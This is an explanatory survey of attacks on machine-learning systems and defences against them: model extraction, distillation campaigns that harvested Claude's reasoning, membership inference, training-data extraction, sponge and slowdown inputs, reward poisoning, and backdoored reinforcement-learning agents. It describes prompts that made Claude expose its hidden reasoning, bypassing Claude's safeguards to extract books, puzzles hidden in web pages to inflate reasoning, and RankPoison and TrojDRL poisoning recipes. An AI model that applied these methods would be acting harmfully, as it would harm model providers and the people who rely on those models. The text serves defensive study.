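Fidelity is harder to achieve by training. In another test, the copy was trained from the same starting parameters as the target, on the same data in the same order. It still matched the target on only 93.7% of test pictures and 73.6% of adversarial ones, because tiny variations in a graphics card's arithmetic grow during training.

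Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) recovered the parameters directly in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. A ReLU network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks where one unit switches on or off. The attacker moves along a line of inputs until the slope suddenly changes, then measures that change along each input coordinate. If the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂, the unit's weight on x₁ is twice its weight on x₂. After doing this for every unit in the first layer, the attacker can use the same method on the next.

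Carlini and colleagues copied a network of 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. The researchers needed to know the network's design, submit any numbers they liked, and see raw outputs with 64-bit precision, which few commercial services would allow.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI language models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter internal list of numbers. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can work out the length of that list and then recover the final layer. The two models' internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. The attack did not reveal the earlier layers, which hold most of the parameters.

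### Rivals that train on a model's answers

The copying that AI companies complain about in 2026 is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" without recovering the teacher's parameters. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes much larger campaigns:

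| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The most valuable material was Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude repeat this reasoning in its visible reply. Instead of the full reasoning, Anthropic normally sends customers a coded reference that lets Claude resume that reasoning in a later message. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and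 presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model.

A student trained this way has its own design and parameters, and may behave differently from the teacher on subjects the exchanges didn't cover. In the terms of Jagielski and colleagues, the copier is after accuracy. A student learns far more from a page of worked reasoning than from a label such as "cat", which may be why copying looks more worthwhile now than in the Instagram experiment. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many outputs the copiers obtain and how much computing power they have for training. The brief also warns that the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

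Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it names and cites the campaigns to support US export controls on chips. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter and notes that many people accuse the American developers of training on other people's data without permission.

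In September three US agencies named six Chinese companies in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

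The claim that mass querying took place seems well supported, but its effect is much less certain. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the gains because Zhipu, for example, used most of its traffic to clean up text it had already collected.

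### Learning about the training data

Membership inference asks whether a particular record was in the training set. This can be sensitive in itself: if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the standard attack in 2016. It relies on models usually being more confident about examples they have already seen:

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data.
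2. Train several "shadow" models on parts of it, keeping a note of which records each one saw.
3. Train a classifier to tell the shadow models' outputs on seen records from their outputs on unseen ones.
4. Query the target with the record in question and give its output to this classifier.

The attack had a median accuracy of 94% on models of shopping behaviour trained through Google's service and 74% on those trained through Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

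Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 1% of the training data's members with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only 50.25% of the time when half of the records tested are members. Average accuracy can also make a useless attack look good. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million are in the training data, and an attack is right about 60% of members and 60% of non-members. It flags 600 members and 399,600 other people, so only about 0.15% of the people it flags are members.

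In 2021 Carlini and colleagues proposed scoring membership-inference attacks by the share of training records they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, about half of them with the record in question and half without. It fits a bell curve to each group's confidence on that record and checks which curve better explains the target model's confidence. This takes account of how hard each record is. High confidence in the label of a strange, mislabelled photograph suggests that the model was trained on it, whereas models are confident about an ordinary cat photograph whether or not they were trained on it.

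On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An older method that flags records with a low loss found practically none at the same rate, although the two had similar average accuracy (63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the older method). In the population of a million, LiRA would flag 84 members and 999 non-members. Most of its flags would still be false alarms, but the proportion that were correct would be about 50 times higher than for the 60% attack.

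Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which makes it harder to detect whether a given text was in the training data. Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA in 2025 on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick out the training text less than 70% of the time.

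Model inversion starts from a class and reconstructs an input. If a face-recognition model has one class per person, an attacker who knows a name can search for the image x that gives that name the highest probability:

x* = argmaxₓ fᵢ(x)

Matt Fredrikson and colleagues produced recognisable faces this way in 2015. With query access alone, each face took about 20,600 queries, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues first used 41,216 queries to extract a copy of the model, then ran the search on the copy. The faces looked the same as those made with the original model. Inversion finds the input that the model scores highest for a class, so it exposes a person only when the class represents that person alone. For a class such as "cat", the result need not resemble any cat in the training data.

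Language models can reproduce text from their training data. In late 2020 Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They selected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability, for instance compared with how well an ordinary file-compression program could shrink them. Of these, 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever eventually made it stop repeating the word and produce other text, some of it memorised. They recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200.

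Developers have since trained models to refuse such requests, but the models can still contain the text. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering about three quarters of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing any safeguards. They had to bypass the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then obtained some entire books almost word for word.

### Inputs that waste time and energy

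A sponge example is an input chosen to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that language models are especially vulnerable because the amount of work depends on the text. Software splits the input into tokens, and the model writes its output one token at a time, so more tokens mean more work. The 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" make 4 tokens, but a single typing error raises this to 7, and 16 characters of alternating letters and slashes make 16. Strange text can also make the model write a very long reply.

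An attacker needs only a way to time the responses. Shumailov and colleagues began with random texts, kept the tenth that took longest to process, joined the beginning of one to the end of another, made random changes, and repeated the process. In tests that measured the work more directly, one English-to-German translator took 26 times as long and used 31 times as much energy on 15-character inputs as on ordinary text. Very short inputs did not slow a text classifier, because it generates no reply. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

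Image classifiers are much less exposed because most do the same calculations for every picture. The attacker can only activate more units, which leaves fewer multiplications by zero for chips designed to skip them. This raised energy use by 1% to 3% on a simulated chip. Networks that vary their workload give attackers more scope, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) lists attacks on object detectors and on networks that adapt their computation to each input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes a poisoning version, in which corrupted training data makes a network more active on all its inputs.

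Slowdown attacks are a worse problem for language models that reason before they answer. In 2025 Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid irrelevant puzzles in web pages that such models might consult. The models still answered correctly but used up to 46 times as many tokens. The attacker never has to query the model, and the victim may be a customer who pays for each token.

Limits on the number of requests don't stop sponge examples, because each one can take as much work to process as 30 normal requests. Shumailov and colleagues recommend measuring how much time or energy normal inputs take, setting a maximum, and returning an error when an input exceeds it. This is reasonable for a translation service, but a car can't just return an error when its camera network runs slowly. Its designers have to plan for the slowest case and give the car a safe fallback, such as slowing to a stop.

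### Hiding scores, limiting queries and marking outputs

Returning less information can slow extraction but does not reliably prevent it. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places barely affects the worked example, since the attacker would compute weights of 0.99 and −1.99. Rounding to one place gives 0.85 and −2.20, and a few more queries would correct most of the error. When services returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Membership inference also works without scores. Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can measure how much a record must change before the model labels it differently. Records the model was trained on tend to need larger changes.

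Rate limits fail against attacks that need few queries, such as the one that copied Amazon's digit classifier with 650. They also fail when the attacker spreads queries across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February come to fewer than 700 per account. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a busy programmer's software could plausibly generate.

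Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic searches for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts aimed at one ability. These searches exposed the campaigns, but often only after the copier had collected millions of answers. Resellers make detection harder by mixing the copier's requests with those of ordinary customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

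A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. Altering responses risks giving worse answers to honest customers who look suspicious. The protection may also fail if copiers train their model further by rewarding correct answers, as the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests.

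Watermarks help an owner prove that a model was copied. The owner of a classifier can train it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs and later try those inputs on a suspected copy. But the copier's queries probably never include the secret inputs, so the copy may not learn the odd answers. Watermarks in text avoid this problem by slightly favouring certain words, chosen with a secret key, throughout every reply. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a student model trained on such text picks up the same preference. With access to the student's parameters, they could detect this preference even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. A copier can weaken the signal by rewriting the text before training on it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) cites a newer watermark, ReasMark, meant to survive the distillation of a model's reasoning.

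### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof, and it protects the training records, not the model. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A small ε means that training would probably have produced much the same model without any one person's record. The tiny number δ allows for rare failures of that guarantee.

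Under the definition, the share of members that a membership inference attack finds can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.74% of members. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the limit at that rate is above 100% and rules out no attack. Real attacks usually find far fewer members than the limit allows, but a developer who relies on this has evidence from tests rather than a proof.

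The standard method, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes each step of ordinary training:

1. Draw a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
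4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a short way downhill.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the developer adds up the privacy loss across all steps to get the final ε.

The noise also hides some of what the model should learn. In 2020 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues reached 66.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε of about 7.5, a record for training a network privately from scratch, while networks trained without privacy exceeded 95%. Soham De and colleagues raised the private record to 81.4% at ε = 8 in 2022, partly by using much larger batches, in which the same amount of noise has less effect. They also reached 86.7% on ImageNet at ε = 8, but only by starting from a network trained without privacy on a separate collection of billions of pictures,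 which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start using differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, much stricter than in the image experiments. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of training passages and found no sign that it could continue them from memory. Google also found that it performs roughly as well as non-private models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately, so VaultGemma can still learn a private fact that appears in many different documents.

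## Tampering with what a reinforcement-learning agent observes and is rewarded for

An attack on an image classifier succeeds or fails on a single picture, but a reinforcement-learning agent acts many times in a row, so small errors can add up. If false observations make a car steer 5 centimetres further towards the kerb at each of ten steps, it ends up half a metre off course.

An attacker can also choose which steps of an episode to attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) note in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an episode of L steps offers 2^L combinations, or more than a million for 20 steps. Many of these achieve nothing, because a wrong action often doesn't reduce the agent's reward. An agent in training also gathers its own data, so an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour early on changes the data it learns from later.

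*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts work published since 2021 into the same four groups that Ilahi and colleagues used: attacks on state, action, reward and model. Most of this work still concerns the state the agent perceives.

### False observations

The first experiments used Atari video games, in which an agent sees the screen and chooses a joystick movement. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three learning algorithms to train agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN estimates the future reward of each action and picks the highest, while TRPO and A3C adjust the probability of each action directly. The researchers then applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame. That method requires a correct label, which a game frame doesn't have,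 so they used the action the agent rated highest, assuming that a trained agent usually chooses well.

With ε at 0.001, the agents' scores often fell by half or more. Such a change is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the altered frame would restore the original. The attacker therefore has to change the numbers after the software has converted the image, and can't do this with a physical change such as a sticker.

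Another version of the attack limited the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one. Each observation was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so at the same ε the attacker could turn 28 of those values from black to white. For a given ε, this version did the most damage. In one Pong frame it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Changes calculated for one agent also harmed others, even those trained with a different algorithm, though less than they harmed the original target. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) independently found that very small changes easily fooled an A3C agent playing Pong.

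An attacker can use false observations to control an agent as well as to confuse it. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Hussenot and colleagues, who altered the frames of Space Invaders to make a DQN agent follow a policy of their choice. This raised the agent's score almost to the average of Rainbow, a stronger learning algorithm.

### Choosing the moment and the destination

In Pong, a wrong move matters when the ball is near the paddle and hardly matters when it is far away. Lin and colleagues found that an attacker can recognise the important moments from the agent's own action probabilities:

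c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

Let c be the agent's highest action probability minus its lowest. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90, "stay" 0.08 and "down" 0.02, then c is 0.88 and the choice probably matters. With probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is only 0.03. The attacker alters a frame only when c passes a threshold, and uses Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take the action it gave the lowest probability.

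Lin and colleagues tried this on DQN and A3C agents in five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step. Attacking fewer steps also leaves fewer false frames for a detector to find. DQN agents were again more vulnerable than A3C agents, except in Pong.

Their other method, the "enchanting attack", lures an agent to a state the attacker has chosen:

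1. Train a network to predict future screens from the current screen and a sequence of actions.
2. Try 2,000 random action sequences in this predictor, keep the 400 that end closest to the chosen state, draw new sequences resembling those, and repeat.
3. Alter the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Look at the frame that actually follows, and plan again from there.

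Replanning at every step lets the attacker recover when the agent doesn't take the intended action. In three of the five games, the attack reached the chosen state more than 70% of the time when that state was up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. Other drivers would presumably make a car's surroundings hard to predict too. Lin and colleagues also chose their target states by taking random actions from the starting point, which is an easier test than steering a car into one particular obstacle.

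A threshold on c does not account for what happens after the current step. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second agent to decide at each step whether to attack. This agent earns reward when the victim changes its action and when the victim's total score falls, and loses reward for attacking often.

### Altered actions and false rewards

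An attacker with access to the connection between the controller and the motors can change an action after the agent has chosen it. Wu and colleagues describe two such attacks by Lee and colleagues. In the first, the attacker makes the change that most reduces the immediate reward. In the second, the attacker plans ahead and uses a limited budget of changes on the steps and motors where they do the most harm.

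Sun, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) that false observations and altered actions have the same effect, since both replace the agent's policy with a different one. Good attacks are therefore easier to find by searching over actions, of which an Atari agent has at most 18, than over the thousands of pixels on the screen. Their method first learns which changes of action would reduce reward the most over a whole episode, then calculates the pixel changes that produce them. It beat earlier attacks throughout their tests on Atari games and simulated robots.

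In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the rewards an agent receives during training. Suppose a car's controller is learning whether to give way at a junction or push in. Giving way earns 1 point and pushing in earns 0.5, and the controller picks whichever action has earned more on average. It tries each action ten times, and an attacker replaces three of the rewards for giving way with −1. The average for giving way is now (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so the controller learns to push in.

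A classifier that kept receiving clean data would soon be less affected by the false examples. This controller, however, now hardly ever gives way, so it collects few untampered rewards for doing so. It needs three of them to bring the average back above 0.5. That takes about 150 decisions if it tries giving way once in every 50, and it cannot recover without trying.

An attacker who controls the training environment can change what follows each action without changing the rewards. Suppose the road beyond the junction is worth 10 points of future reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Giving way is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and pushing in is worth 9.5. If a doctored simulator sends the car into a dead end worth nothing 6% of the times it gives way, the value of giving way falls to 1 + 0.94 × 9 = 9.46, and pushing in looks better. To get the same result with false rewards of −1, the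 attacker would have to replace just over 25% of the rewards for giving way, because each false reward affects only one step, whereas a dead end removes all the reward that would have followed.

According to Wu and colleagues, Rakhsha and colleagues worked out the smallest changes to rewards and environments that make an agent adopt a chosen policy, and tested them on small grid worlds. Sarkar and colleagues showed that an attacker can also succeed by delaying or dropping real rewards, without inventing false ones. Doing this at random left DQN agents little better than chance at Atari games, and a targeted version produced the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the targeted states. Language models trained on human ratings face a similar risk. In an attack called RankPoison, the attacker reverses selected human preferences between pairs of replies so that the model learns, for example, to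 write longer replies.

### Backdoored agents

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted the first backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents. Their trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of an Atari screen. To make the agent respond to it with a chosen action, they changed the training as follows:

1. Add the patch to a tiny share of the frames, at regular intervals.
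2. On half of these frames, replace the agent's action with the chosen one and set the reward to +1.
3. On the other half, replace it with any other action and set the reward to −1.

The attack needs the punishments because the learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for that situation. If every patched frame earned +1, the average would also be 1, and the chosen action would score no better than average. With equal numbers of +1 and −1, the average is 0, so the chosen action scores 1 above it and every other action scores 1 below.

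In six Atari games, the backdoored agents played as well as normal ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, could be enough to implant the backdoor. The attack also worked when the attacker supplied only the training environment and could not change the agent's actions. The attacker instead observed what the agent did on each patched frame and set the reward accordingly. A carmaker that trains its controller in someone else's simulator is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Existing backdoor defences did not help because they were designed for classifiers.

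TrojDRL requires someone to alter the frames before they reach the agent. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, a 2021 paper, describes triggers that the environment itself produces, which could include a pattern in how several agents interact. For a self-driving car, the trigger might be a certain sequence of braking by the vehicle ahead, which would leave nothing odd in the camera images.

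*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes two attacks that need less access than TrojDRL. One hides in the software component that stores the agent's experience during training, and the other changes the network's weights after training. Both performed about as well as TrojDRL or better. The paper found a substantial gap in existing detectors, which mostly look for triggers in the observations.

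### The state-adversarial decision process

Defenders needed a precise statement of what an agent should withstand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker, ν, to the Markov decision process:

aₜ ∼ π(ν(sₜ)), with ν(sₜ) ∈ B(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ∼ P(sₜ, aₜ)

B(s) is the set of false observations that the attacker may show the agent in place of the true state s, such as everything within a perturbation budget. The agent chooses its action from the false observation, but the action's effect depends on the true state. For example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position may plan a route that would be safe from the reported position, and hit a wall.

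A small example from the same paper shows how much this changes. There are three states and two actions, and the right action earns 1 point. The attacker may show any state in place of any other:

| True state | Right action | State the attacker shows | Action the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 2 | 2 | Action 1 |
| 2 | Action 1 | 1 | Action 2 |
| 3 | Action 1 | 1 | Action 2 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best ordinary policy earns 100 points without an attack and 0 with one. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin gets 50 with or without the attack, because it ignores what it observes. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3, because that action moves it back and forth between them, but 0 if it starts in state 1, because the action keeps it there. Under attack, no policy based only on the current observation does best from every starting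 state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one that does.

A policy can better withstand tampered observations if it remembers earlier ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) put an agent on a grid with a target and several traps, and let the attacker shift its apparent position by one square. Under this attack, the agent's normal policy repeatedly led it into a trap, while a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward. The agent contained no neural network, so an agent's policy can make it fragile even if its perception is perfect.

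### A penalty for inconsistent actions

The 2020 paper proves a limit on how much an attacker can take from a given policy:

largest loss of value ≤ α · max D(π(s), π(ŝ)), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s)

Here D, the total variation distance, measures how much the action probabilities change. If they go from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, D is 0.2. The constant α is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest possible reward. So an agent can't lose much reward if slight changes to its observation hardly change its behaviour.

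As a guarantee, this is very weak. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800, but no policy can earn more than 100. The limit rules nothing out unless D stays below about 0.005. Its main use is to suggest what to train for, and Zhang and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L(θ) + κ · Σₛ max D(π(s), π(ŝ)), where each maximum runs over ŝ in B(s)

L is the ordinary loss, and κ sets the strength of the penalty, which resembles the one in TRADES. For a robot with continuous movements, D is the squared change in the intended movement, scaled by how much the policy normally varies. For a DQN agent, the penalty applies when a false frame could make another action look better than the original choice, or almost as good.

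A gradient search for the worst ŝ never moves if it starts at s, because the difference between the two actions and the gradient of that difference are both zero there. The researchers either added random noise to the search or calculated an upper limit on the difference with the linear relaxations that verifiers use.

They compared the smoothness penalty with ordinary adversarial training, in which the agent learns while an attacker alters its observations. The simulated robots earn reward mainly for moving forwards. A one-legged robot called Hopper earned 3,168 points after normal training and 733 under the strongest attack tried. After adversarial training on half of its steps, it earned 174 even without an attack. With the smoothness penalty, it earned 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 with one. On a simulated humanoid, the penalty raised the reward from 884 to 6,074 under attack and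 from 5,271 to 6,624 without one.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for why adversarial training can go badly wrong. The effects of an attack build up over an episode, so an attack of fixed strength tends to be too harsh or too mild. A harsh attack may make the task impossible, and the agent then never gets experience of doing it well. The paper proposes adjusting the attack according to how critical the current state is, so that the agent can always succeed despite it.

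In four Atari games, a budget of 1/255 was enough to ruin ordinary DQN agents:

| Game | Ordinary agent: no attack | Ordinary agent: attacked | With smoothness penalty: no attack | With smoothness penalty: attacked | Actions proved unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

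In RoadRunner, the fourth game, an agent trained with the penalty scored about 44,700 with or without an attack, but the researchers could prove for only 47.5% of its actions that an attack could not change them.

An earlier defence also failed in these tests. Behzadan and Munir had reported that training on attacked frames improved an agent's Pong score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to −5. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent this way and attacked it with ten steps of PGD, it scored −21.

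### Training against an attacker that learns

The smoothness penalty was less effective than the 2020 tests suggested. Once an agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack on it is another reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses how to change the agent's observation, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues trained attackers this way in 2021. The attacker doesn't need the agent's gradients, because it can treat the agent as part of the environment.

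On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the strongest earlier attack cut an undefended agent's reward from 5,687 to 268. The learned attacker cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. An agent trained with the smoothness penalty kept a reward of 3,412 under the strongest of the 2020 attacks and 2,511 under the learned attacker, about a quarter less.

An older form of adversarial training, by Pattanaik and colleagues, did worse than no defence on two of the four simulated robots tested. Under the strongest attack, agents trained this way scored 291 points on Hopper, compared with 636 for undefended agents, and 733 on the two-legged Walker2d, compared with 1,086.

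The 2021 paper's own defence trains the agent and the attacker in turn, so the agent always faces an attacker that has adapted to it. The best version also gives the agent a memory of earlier observations and keeps the smoothness penalty. Each cell below shows the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any of the attacks tried:

| Robot | No defence | Smoothness penalty | Learned attacker, memory and penalty |
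|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Each part of the defence seems to matter. On Ant, an agent trained against a learned attacker, but without memory or the penalty, scored only 33 points under attack. Adding memory raised this to 716. A stronger penalty cannot replace the other parts, because an agent can most easily become perfectly consistent by ignoring its observations. With the strongest penalty tried on Hopper, the reward without an attack fell to 1,436.

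The researchers trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness, which is more careful than reporting the best. The figures are still upper limits on robustness, since a better attack can only lower them. Sun and colleagues published a better attack a few months later and used it in adversarial training, which made agents more robust in many tasks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) introduces an attack that learns which parts of a robot's observation to alter. It does more long-term damage than earlier attacks, and training against it also improves robustness.

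### Certified actions and certified reward

The last column of the Atari table comes from certificates. For some frames, the linear relaxations prove that no change within the budget alters the agent's choice. If they prove this for every frame of an episode, the score is guaranteed against any attack within the budget. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in Pong.

If a single frame is uncertified, an attacker may be able to change the agent's action there, and the game then continues through positions that nobody has checked. At BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4%, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about 16 uncertified frames. The 2020 paper concluded that certifying the reward was impossible for most tasks because environments are so complex.

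Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi got round this in 2021 by extending randomised smoothing to whole episodes. The agent adds random noise to every observation, and the proof covers the final result even if individual actions change. An agent that wins 90% of its games under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 still wins at least 61% against an attacker whose changes over the whole game have a total L2 size of 0.5. This holds even if the attacker adapts to everything that has happened so far.

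A single L2 budget has to cover the entire game, and an attacker who can alter every frame, as in the experiments on Atari agents, soon exceeds it. Changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by 1/255 amounts to an L2 distance of 0.33, so a total budget of 0.5 allows this for only two frames.

### Recent defences and the lack of physical tests

Some recent defences repeat the mistakes researchers made with image classifiers. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) protects a driving agent in a highway simulator by cleaning each observation in three ways and averaging the results. One method adds random noise, and the others rebuild the observation from patterns found in clean data. An attack using the fast gradient sign method cut the agent's average reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from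 0.03 to 0.50. With the defence, the reward recovered to 18.38 and the collision rate fell to 0.09.

The attack in this test used the undefended agent's gradient and ignored the cleaning. An attacker who knew about the defence could compute gradients through the two rebuilding steps and average them over the random noise, as Athalye and colleagues did against image defences in 2018. The published figures are therefore evidence only that the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

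*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that networks trained by reinforcement learning resist direct gradient attacks better than networks trained on labelled examples, but remain vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from the label-trained networks. Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as one sign of a hidden gradient. The 2026 paper distinguishes making gradients harder to use from reducing the number of adversarial examples, and leaves attacks designed specifically for networks trained by reinforcement learning to future work.

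An agent's consecutive observations should be consistent with each other, which gives defenders a way to detect tampering that they don't have with classifiers. A detector can predict the next frame from the previous ones and compare it with the frame that arrives. Mohan and colleagues cite work in which this method caught every attack on some benchmarks. Those results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows about the detector and could make changes gradually enough to match its predictions.

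Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Almost all of the 24 papers in Wu and colleagues' table report tests on video games, grid worlds, simulated robots or simulated vehicles. Yamabe and colleagues developed one of the more realistic attacks, which makes an agent imitate a chosen behaviour without access to the agent's policy, but they tested it on a simulated robot arm and a driving simulator. One exception is *Beyond Crash*, whose patches steered a physical test platform.

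In a simulator, the attacker can usually write any numbers into the agent's observation at every step. Someone with that much access to a real car might find it simpler to send false commands to the steering. False observations are a more serious threat when the attacker can interfere with a sensor from outside, for example by jamming or imitating GPS signals or by marking the road. Those attacks have to work despite changes in distance, lighting and movement, and they rarely allow a separate, precisely calculated change at every step. The simulated results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a robot or car, although the markers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane show that an attacker may need to change very little.

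## Opponents trained to defeat a reinforcement-learning agent

Few attackers can directly alter an agent's observations, but anyone who shares a road, a market or a game with the agent affects what it observes by acting. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that an opponent can make an agent fail this way, without changing any pixels or breaking the rules. The opponent follows an adversarial policy, which is a way of acting trained to make one particular agent (the victim) fail.

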